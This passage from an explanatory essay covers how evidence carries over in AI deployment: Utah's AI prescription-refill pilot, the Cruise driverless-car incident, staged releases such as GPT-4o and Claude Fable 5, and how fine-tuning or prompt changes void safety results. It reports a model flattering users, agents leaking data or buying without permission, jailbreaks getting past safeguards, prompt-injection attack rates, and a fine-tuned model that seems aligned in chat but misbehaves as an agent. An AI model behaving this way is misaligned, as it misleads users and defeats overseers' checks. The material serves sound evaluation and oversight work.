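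The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that a doctor reviewed every refill decision, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". That is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about later phases, because no doctor approves renewals beforehand in phase three. To address that concern, the state relied on its promise to require evidence of consistent safety in each phase before the next begins, and on its power to change or cancel the pilot at any time. It also invited the board to examine how often doctors agreed with the program and how often it passed cases on.

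The American College of Physicians (2026), whose members include 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, objected to that first measure in June. It argued in a letter to the board that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe for independent use. It wants evaluators to measure whether the program misses clinically important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or works less well for underserved groups. It also wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence from varied settings before any move to automatic renewals.

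The college treats the cases that doctors questioned as a reason to keep doctors reviewing prescriptions. Those cases alone don't justify permanent review, because doctors question each other's decisions too. But in each one, review before the prescription went out could have changed what happened to the patient, and phase three would remove that review.

By July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has also set up a working group with the medical board.

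### The pilot by late 2026

The public radio station KUER published newer figures on 22 October, from company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. As Nonalgorithmic summarises them, patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is at most about 26 per cent, far below the 72 per cent in the early results. The two percentages probably count different things, because some people presumably asked for drugs that were not on the list, failed the identity check or gave up before the program reached a decision. It is less likely that the program had started renewing a much smaller share of the requests it assessed.

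In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there were safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were completed renewals, the rate was at least 2 per cent, roughly in line with the 3 per cent of early cases in which neither doctor found renewal appropriate. At 2 per cent, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would send out about 2,000 that two doctors would have questioned on safety grounds, unless a pharmacist, the patient or an improved program stopped them. The figures don't show how many of those would injure someone.

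Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. Even if it would have heard of any that occurred, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the adverse event rate of 0.5 per cent, or one in 200, based on 600 renewals. That bound applies to renewals that doctors check. The 13 flagged cases are much more informative about the program alone than the absence of adverse events.

The number of completed renewals also limits how far the pilot can have moved towards automation. Under the original rule, 600 prescriptions would have been more than enough for the pilot to stop reviewing every decision before it went out. Under the new rule, fewer than 600 completed renewals can have brought at most two groups of medicines to the 250 mark. The state has started its own review of the data with ten volunteer clinicians. The pilot's first year ended in October and it needed a state decision to continue,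 but Nonalgorithmic's account of 19 November still describes the service as running.

Utah has approved more systems of this kind. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

### Reviewers who look less closely

Human review can weaken long before anyone formally removes it. The UK's AI Airlock, the sandbox in which TORTUS tested its note-taking software, found that users scrutinise a system's output less as they come to trust it. The American College of Physicians warns of the same risk, known as automation bias, in Utah.

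The effect can make a pilot look better as it becomes less safe. Program B from the table makes 20 errors per 1,000 cases. At first, its reviewers correct 18 of them and miss two. A few months later, they correct 12 and miss eight. Four times as many errors now reach people, but the agreement rate has risen from 98.2 to 98.8 per cent. A manager who sees only that rate might conclude that the program has improved and the reviewers are no longer needed.

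Planted errors are useful here because evaluators know how many there are. If reviewers find 18 of 20 in the first month and 12 of 20 in the sixth, the rise in agreement probably comes from reviewers missing more errors. Without this measurement, evaluators can't treat a rising agreement rate as evidence that the program is improving.

Which month's record carries over also matters. Figures from the first weeks were collected while reviewers were alert. If the product will keep a human reviewer permanently, as TORTUS's does, the later figures are more relevant because they are closer to how people will use it.

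### From safety drivers to empty seats in California

Self-driving cars have gone through the same transition in public. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without a driver, and a third for deployment, which lets the public use the cars. A separate state commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. To test without a driver, a company must certify that it has tested the cars under conditions like those they will meet, and it must keep a communication link to each car.

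In April 2025, the department proposed rules that keep these steps and require at least 50,000 test miles before an ordinary car can move from one to the next. That many miles gives only weak evidence about crashes. After 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is 6,000 per 100 million miles, about 30 times the human rate of 190 that Kalra and Paddock used. The minimum can keep out cars with serious and frequent faults, but other evidence is needed to show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

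For years, the best-known public record from these tests was the number of disengagements, the times a driver took over from the automated system. Much like a doctor's correction in Utah, a disengagement records a problem that somebody noticed, so the count depends on the supervisor as well as the car. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if the cars are identical. Counts are also lower on quiet roads than on busy ones.

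*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a September 2026 paper by Lin and colleagues, warns about this kind of evidence. A company can fully comply with a reporting rule and still not have measured how safe its cars are without a driver. Disengagements can help engineers find faults, and a sudden rise on the same roads, with the same drivers and instructions, is a reason to investigate. But disengagement counts are poor evidence for ranking companies or estimating how often driverless cars will crash.

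The same events are better used to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, did this in 2020 for 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained driver at the wheel. The cars had 18 real collisions or minor contacts. Waymo then simulated each case in which the driver had intervened, this time without the intervention, and found another 29. On these figures, there would have been 47 contacts without the drivers, 2.6 times as many as actually occurred. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries.

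Waymo's simulation gives separate estimates of the car's errors and the driver's contribution, which Utah's agreement rates do not. Their accuracy depends on Waymo's assumptions about how the car and other road users would have behaved. Doing the same for a prescription would mean simulating a patient's next three months on the wrong drug, which is much harder.

Once the driver has gone, a company can count crashes directly. Lin and colleagues cite a study of 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles, which found about 85 per cent fewer crashes with reported injuries than a human benchmark. The study's researchers worked for Waymo, and the benchmark involved some judgement, but the result doesn't depend on assumptions about what an absent driver would have done. It is good evidence that removing the driver did not make those cars more dangerous than human-driven ones in the places they served.

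Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had an excellent disengagement record. In the year to November 2022, it reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles of testing with safety drivers, or one every 96,000 miles. In August 2023, California allowed it to run a paid driverless service throughout San Francisco at all hours.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and did not recognise that she was under the car.

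Testing with safety drivers was unlikely to reveal this fault. A person behind the wheel would normally take control after a crash, so the software would rarely carry out its next decision. The same applies to any system whose supervisor steps in at the first sign of trouble. Its test record will contain little evidence of how it behaves after its first mistake, which it may have to handle alone in the field.

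Remote staff still assisted Cruise's cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time, according to Kyle Vogt, then the company's chief executive. Their help did not stop the car from moving with the woman underneath it.

On 24 October, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but not its permit to test with safety drivers. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had at first shown them video only up to the car's first stop, which left out the dragging. Cruise disputed this. With no safety driver to give a separate account, regulators depended heavily on the company's recordings and its willingness to explain them.

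## What does a limited release show about a general one?

A developer that doesn't know how a system will behave without close supervision can limit how many people it reaches at first. In staged deployment, the developer releases the system to successively larger or less restricted groups and uses each group's experience to decide whether to continue. Utah's prescription pilot does this by reducing doctors' review as patient numbers grow. Software companies more often do it by changing the share of users who get a new version.

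### Designing the stages

Before each stage, the developer has to decide how many people will get the new version, what to measure, and which results would justify moving to the next stage or returning everyone to the old version. For a chatbot that handles a million conversations a day, the developer might give a new version to a random 1 per cent of users for a week, compare their complaints with everyone else's, and have staff read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations with the new version. The developer would expand the release to 10 per cent of users if complaints had not clearly risen and staff had found no serious failures. By the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 conversations puts the rate of serious failures below 1 in 1,000 with about 95 per cent confidence. The developer would return everyone to the old version if complaints rose by more than a set amount or anyone confirmed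 a serious failure.

Returning to the old version should require less evidence than expanding the release. A false alarm delays an update by a few days, but a missed fault reaches ten times as many people at the next stage. The developer also has to keep the old version ready to run.

### Failures that appear at 1, 10 and 100 per cent

Suppose users of this chatbot report one in every hundred failures. The table shows the rarest failures that have a 95 per cent chance of happening at least once in a day, and the rarest that have the same chance of being reported to the developer at least once in a day.

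| Share of traffic | Conversations in a day | Rarest failure likely to happen | Rarest failure likely to be reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 33 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

A failure that affects 1 conversation in 10,000 happens about once a day at 1 per cent of traffic and 100 times a day at full release. On average it happens 100 times before anyone reports it, whatever the size of the stage, so the smaller stage only spreads those failures over 100 days instead of one. The smaller stage helps more once the report arrives. If the developer takes two days to withdraw the new version, the failure happens about 2 more times at 1 per cent of traffic and about 200 more times at full release. Developers can find the failure sooner by reading conversations themselves instead of waiting for a report.

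The smaller stages have an advantage over full release in detecting common failures, because most users still have the old version and provide a comparison. If 1 per cent of conversations normally end in a complaint, a day at 1 per cent of traffic gives the developer an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to about 1.3 per cent. A day at 10 per cent of traffic gives the same chance of detecting a rise to 1.1 per cent. At full release, the developer can compare the new version only with earlier weeks, when people may have been asking for different things.

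### How early users differ from later ones

These calculations assume that the first users resemble the later ones. Random selection largely ensures this, but many limited releases begin with staff, volunteers or approved organisations. Staff know what the system is for and ask clear questions, so they rarely see the failures that vague or incomplete requests cause. They may also give it harder work than the public will, which makes it look worse. Volunteers tend to like new products and forgive their faults. Approved organisations have little reason to attack the system, and could lose access if they did.

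A developer that records users' skill levels during a limited release can reweight the results to match the general public. It can't do the same for hostile intent if the limited release included no attackers, because it has no results from attackers to reweight.

Even randomly chosen users differ from later ones in how long they have had the system. However many people take part in a one-week stage, none of them will have used the new version for a month, so the developer can't know whether people come to rely on it too much or stop checking its answers over time.

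### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019 it announced the model but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. The small version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

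OpenAI released a larger version of the model at each stage, and anyone could download it. People who wanted to misuse the model may have ignored the small versions because the text wasn't good enough. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version, released in August, and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. The last step was small by this measure, which made experience with the August version more relevant to the full model.

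OpenAI could not undo the release, because it had no way to recall files that people had downloaded. Waiting longer would have achieved little, since two researchers from Brown University had already published their own model of the same size.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that flattered users went through a process much closer to the invented example. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and finally an A/B test. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users.

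The A/B test looked good because it measured the wrong thing, and a larger test would only have measured the same thing more precisely. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI had also begun training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this update, so it had partly trained the model to do well on a measure it then used to approve the model. The test was also poor at detecting effects that build up over time. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

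OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy, and its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work. The company had also judged several changes to the model separately. Each looked beneficial, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

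The release was too quick to provide another check. It began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. If OpenAI had held the release at 10 per cent of users over the weekend, far fewer people would have received the flattering answers, although it might have needed longer to notice the problem.

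Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and proposed an extra "alpha" stage with volunteer users for some releases. The first change matters most, because under it the experts' doubts could have stopped the update. That change may also delay some good updates, and OpenAI gives no figures on how often its testers' doubts are wrong.

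### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws largely by itself. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and later to about 150 more, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. It hoped to release other models with similar abilities once it had better safeguards, which it would first try on a less capable model. The week after announcing this, Anthropic released the less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the public with new safeguards against hacking.

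On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is a newer model than Mythos Preview, not the same model with safeguards added. Anthropic also offers it to vetted partners as Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen conversations for requests about hacking, biology and some other subjects, and the older Opus 4.8 usually answers those requests instead.

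Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 combines old and new evidence:

| Question | Main evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How well can the model hack without safeguards? | Tests of Mythos 5 | New |
| How much can it help a Fable user to hack? | Opus 4.8's results, plus tests of whether the classifiers respond | Mostly earlier |
| Can attackers get round the safeguards? | Attacks on Fable, and many more on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Both |
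| Can it automate AI research? | Staff use, capability trends and outside tests | New |
| Will it act against its users' or developer's wishes? | The risk analysis for Mythos Preview, updated with tests of Mythos 5 | Both |
| How does it handle subjects such as suicide and politics? | Tests of the new model | New |

The partners' experience with Mythos Preview was evidence of what such a model could do for defenders. It was little use for predicting misuse by the public, because Anthropic had chosen the partners and its terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, instead cites red-teaming results to support the company's claim that the safeguards were ready.

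The announcement mentions an outside competition that produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards for most or all hacking tasks, in more than 1,000 hours. According to Anthropic's system card, the public part of the competition received about 100,000 attempts, all against another model, Opus 4.8. Two succeeded, but only on individual tasks. A private competition on Fable received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. The two models used the same main classifier, but the probe that first screens each conversation reads the model's internal activity, so Anthropic had to train a separate one for each model. The results for Opus 4.8 are therefore good evidence about the shared classifier but weaker evidence about Fable's whole defence. Participants also couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as some real attackers could.

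The UK's AISI tested Fable's final safeguards. Within hours it found a way to get answers to single hacking questions, and about two days later it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. It could not reliably get the model to complete long attacks.

Anthropic reported no separate hacking scores for Fable, reasoning that its classifiers would pass such work to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, so Fable, the stronger model, had already done some of the work. The reasoning also doesn't apply to users who get around the classifiers.

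One of the repeated tests shows why Anthropic could not reuse Mythos Preview's record. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Without extra safeguards, 29.7 per cent of these attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in a web browser, compared with 5.9 per cent against Mythos Preview, although Mythos 5 was newer and more capable. Anthropic then updated its safeguards, and none of the attacks succeeded against them.

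The wider audience also made other tests more important. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview put tests of user wellbeing and political bias in an appendix because so few people would use the model. For the public release, Anthropic tested the new model on these subjects and found that some of its responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It says new instructions for its chat service largely fixed this. General release also meant governments and other AI developers could use the model in important work. To check whether the model would behave differently there, Anthropic ran what it calls "a few very lightweight assessments", which are weak support for a claim about high-stakes use.

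### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either new model to foreign nationals, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Access returned on 1 July.

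The bypass was consistent with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The dispute was about whether a narrower one was enough to withdraw the model. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that withdrawing models on that basis across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could use them in an attack and how easy they are to find. These scores would help most if developers and regulators agreed before a release which score would trigger a withdrawal.

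Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low" for Mythos Preview and kept that rating for Fable 5. It raised the rating to "low" for Fable 5.1 because reports of incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

### The risk to people in the early stages

The best argument for staged deployment is that no other method combines real users, real tasks and normal use over time. OpenAI's test scores for the GPT-4o update conflicted with its expert testers' judgments, and a weekend of public use settled the question. Releasing a system to everyone at once would provide the same evidence but affect more people.

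The objection to random selection is that it exposes people to risks nobody has measured, often without their knowledge. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be a fairly subtle change, so it didn't announce it in advance, and some of the people who received it were asking for deeply personal advice. Using only volunteers would answer much of this objection, but volunteers are less like later users than a random sample is. Random selection is easier to defend if the likely failures are minor and reversible and earlier tests have made severe ones unlikely.

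Users' consent doesn't protect other people, such as the customers of a company that someone attacks with a jailbroken model. Limiting a release to vetted organisations protects those people, but it provides almost no evidence about attackers. Anthropic had to get that evidence from red-teamers, and AISI was still testing Fable's safeguards when the public got access.

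## Which changes to a system void its earlier test results?

A test result describes the version that produced it. It may not apply to the product people use, either because the testers had a different version or because the developer has changed the product since.

### Tested and released versions

During training, developers save copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints. Outside evaluators need time to test, so they often receive an unfinished copy. miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists several cases. The UK's AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, seven days before its launch. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days in April 2026 to assess two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. xAI (2026) gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 to test its refusals,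 but the results xAI itself reports come from the final version unless it states otherwise.

Some evaluators get the finished model. METR (2026), which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is little doubt about which model its results describe. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication.

Some questions are better answered by testing a version other than the released one. A released model refuses many requests about biological weapons, which hides how much it could help. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic therefore gave its expert red-teamers a "helpful-only" snapshot without the usual safeguards, generally from earlier in training. Anthropic calls this snapshot representative, but the experts' ratings apply to the released model only if it gained little relevant skill in the rest of its training.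 Some of Anthropic's automated biology tests used the final version, which provides a partial check. In a summary a few pages earlier, Anthropic writes that all the evaluations in that section used the final snapshot, which appears to contradict these details.

Late training can noticeably change what a model can do. An early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

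Safeguards can also change after testing. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then revised its safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. AISI's finding therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and the evidence that the revised ones worked came from red-teaming that OpenAI organised.

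### The Llama 4 leaderboard score

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In its announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

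The version Meta released for download differed from the experimental one. According to The Decoder (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it. Meta had disclosed the difference, but a reader who saw only the model's name and score would have wrongly assumed that the score applied to the released version.

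*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish every variant's results. Publishing only the best result inflates the score, even if the company releases that same variant. If all 27 were equally good, the highest score would, by chance alone, be on average about two standard errors above the true value. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, but this selection effect doesn't depend on their judgement.

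### What can change after the tests

A system can change a great deal without getting a new name. The effect on earlier results depends on which part changes:

| What changes | Results most likely to lapse | Results more likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, through retraining or fine-tuning | Refusals, accuracy and other behaviour, even on subjects the training did not cover | Tests of software outside the model, such as access controls |
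| The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions | Refusals, tone and when the model asks for approval | Tests of what the model can do under other instructions |
| Tools and permissions | Rates of harmful actions and resistance to hidden instructions | Accuracy on questions that need no tools |
| Safeguards around the model | Success rates of attacks | Tests of the model without safeguards |
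| A supplier's underlying model | Almost everything about the outputs | Tests of the buyer's own software |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Results for long-term users | Results for new users |

Developers sometimes carry a result over because the weights are the same. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly, since both use the same underlying model. That inference is a reasonable starting point, but a system's instructions can also affect its behaviour. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with no system prompt.

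OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a change in instructions can affect test results. OpenAI gave models office tasks with opportunities to cause harm, such as leaking data or making purchases without permission, and tested them with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8 per cent of cases without the policy and 8.0 per cent with it. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 3.4 per cent without it and 3.0 per cent with it. Removing the policy from Sol would more than double its rate of unintended outcomes without any change to its weights. The policy's benefit for Sol also didn't carry over to Astra, where the policy made little difference.

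A model's name does not reliably identify its version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT moved to a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, while the company's coding product kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI also warns that it compares new models with the latest versions of older ones, so the older models' scores may differ from those it published at launch.

Published reports can also change. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had run the test with the wrong settings. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. A buyer who relies on a score therefore needs to know the report's date as well as the exact version and settings.

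### How fine-tuning alters safety

Many companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Even harmless examples can weaken the model's refusals, sometimes in places the company would not think to check. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained Tiny Aya Global, a small open model, on 1,800 ordinary instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, as a business might for a support assistant. They then sent it 291 harmful requests in each language and had an automatic classifier check the answers.

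The share of Korean answers that the classifier flagged rose from 5.2 to 17.9 per cent. The researchers detected no change in English. The Korean rate rose about as much when they left out the Korean training examples, so a company that tested only the languages it had trained on could have missed the problem too.

The fine-tuning also affected the measurement. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which answers came from the fine-tuned model, confirmed that unsafe answers had increased, but their estimates of the increase were only about 40 to 75 per cent as large as the classifier's. One of the researchers, also reading the answers without knowing their source, detected no increase. The share of answers to harmless Korean requests that the classifier flagged rose by 5.5 percentage points after fine-tuning, which suggests that it was reacting partly to a change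 in style. A developer who uses the same automatic grader before and after an update can't assume that its errors will cancel out.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found similarly uneven effects across 357 versions of six small models, most of them fine-tuned on harmless examples in one of nine languages. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, one model complied with four times as many harmful requests in that language. Fine-tuning the same model in English hardly changed its English results. Some other models became more likely to refuse. Changes in general ability did not reliably track changes in safety, so a good score on an ordinary knowledge test is weak evidence that a model is still safe after fine-tuning.

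Both studies used models with at most about 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the effect sizes may not apply to larger models. But the studies are good evidence against assuming that safety results still hold after a model is trained on harmless data.

Other changes are hard to detect because the failures are rare or depend on the task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews research on nine open models that were fine-tuned on code with security flaws. They gave misaligned answers 0.68 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent without that training. At that rate, a re-test with 100 questions would have about an even chance of finding no misaligned answers. The rate doubled when the researchers asked for answers in a structured data format. In another experiment, further safety training made a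 model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

*SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing this kind of damage, uses several benchmarks because no single benchmark reliably summarizes a model's safety. Repairs have side effects. Nikkumbh and colleagues reduced the rise in flagged Korean answers by mixing a few dozen of the original model's refusals into the training data, but the model then refused more harmless requests. A repaired model is another new version, so its developer has to test it again for both problems.

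### Showing that an update is no worse

Developers often say that a new version performs "comparably" to the old one. In its report on the August update, OpenAI uses the word to mean that it found no statistically significant difference. The table shows the share of safe responses in four of its tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations and leave out the product's additional safeguards:

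| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 90.6% |

OpenAI says the falls between June and August in the first three rows are statistically significant. It added a safeguard against sexual content and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in experiments with real users. It calls the extremism result comparable, although the failure rate rose from 5.7 to 9.4 per cent.

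The published extremism scores are consistent with a test of only 53 conversations, with three failures in June and five in August. Two extra failures could easily be chance, but the test can't rule out a serious decline. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the increase in the failure rate is about 12 percentage points. The lack of a statistically significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the update is no worse. OpenAI used similar reasoning for GPT-5.5, which it described as on par with its predecessor partly because most of the declines were not statistically significant.

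A non-inferiority test requires the developer to show that an update has not made the system unacceptably worse. Before seeing any results, the developer chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening it will accept. The update passes only if the data rule out a worsening of that size or more. Drug researchers use the same method when a new treatment is cheaper or easier to take than the old one and needs only to work about as well.

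Suppose a program makes errors in 3 per cent of cases, and its developer sets the margin at 1 percentage point. The developer wants at most a 5 per cent chance of passing an update that is a full point worse, and an 80 per cent chance of passing one that is exactly as good. If p is the error rate and d is the margin, the number of cases needed for each version is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

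The first two numbers are the normal distribution values for the 5 and 80 per cent requirements. With p = 0.03 and a margin of d = 0.01, each version needs about 3,600 test cases. Halving the margin to half a percentage point raises that to about 14,400.

Suppose the old version makes 108 errors in 3,600 cases, or 3 per cent. If the new version makes 115, the error rate rises by an estimated 0.2 percentage points, with a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.9, so it passes. If it makes 125, the upper bound is about 1.2 points and it fails. The difference is not statistically significant in either case, so a developer who looked only for a significant difference would have approved the new version both times.

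Testing both versions on the same cases usually requires fewer cases than testing each on separate ones. The number needed depends on how often one version is right and the other wrong. If that happens in 2 per cent of cases, and each version is equally likely to be the right one, about 1,240 cases are enough. The developer has to give both versions the same inputs, which is easy for scans or insurance claims but harder for conversations.

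The margin should depend on how much harm an error could do. An extra error in every 100 cases might be acceptable for a program that sorts routine mail, but not for one that checks drug interactions. If a serious error happens once in 10,000 cases and the developer wants to rule out a doubling of that rate, the developer needs about 124,000 cases per version under the formula. Aiming tests at the part of the system that changed is usually more practical.

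An average can also hide a decline in performance for one group. If Korean speakers make up 2 per cent of an assistant's users, their error rate could rise by 10 percentage points while the overall rate rises by only 0.2. Developers therefore need separate margins for the groups and failures that matter most, and enough cases to test each one.

### Deciding in advance which changes are allowed

American law lets the makers of medical devices agree some updates with the regulator beforehand. Normally, a company needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can avoid this for changes that follow an authorised predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A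 plan has three parts, shown here for the invented message-sorting program that two clinics tried out:

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the company intends to make | Retrain the model every three months on messages from the same kinds of clinic |
| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | Test 3,600 new messages with each version, and allow an error rate less than one point above the original's |
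| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and together, and how the protocol controls them | Retraining may cause the program to miss rare emergencies, so test those separately |

The company can then release updates that pass the agreed tests without asking the FDA again. If an update fails those tests or falls outside the plan's description, the ordinary rules apply. The plan replaces the old test results with new evidence of a kind the FDA has already accepted.

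An early example was Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart by telling them how to move the probe. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the law mentioned plans for future modifications, and later highlighted the company's use of one.

The UK has not yet put these plans into its medical device regulations, but its regulator supports their use. In February 2026, regulators, clinicians, researchers and companies discussed how the plans could work at a workshop held by the AI Airlock. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the participants' views, which are not official policy. They agreed that a plan should not cover changes to a device's purpose or an increase in its risk class. They also thought a company should not use a plan for any change whose effects it can't adequately monitor.

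One product they discussed was a language model that summarises patients' records for clinicians. Participants thought small changes to its prompt could probably fit within a plan if the company documented them and performance stayed within agreed limits. They considered switching to another version of the underlying model riskier and, in most cases, likely to fall outside the plan. That is a sensible default, but a prompt can matter a great deal, as shown by OpenAI's approval policy, which cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes by more than half. The agreed performance limits are therefore a more important protection than classing a change as small.

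Participants also noted that a supplier may change an underlying model without the device maker knowing. A plan can't control such a change. Device makers can reduce this problem by contracting for a fixed, dated version of the model and regularly running known cases to check that the outputs have not shifted.

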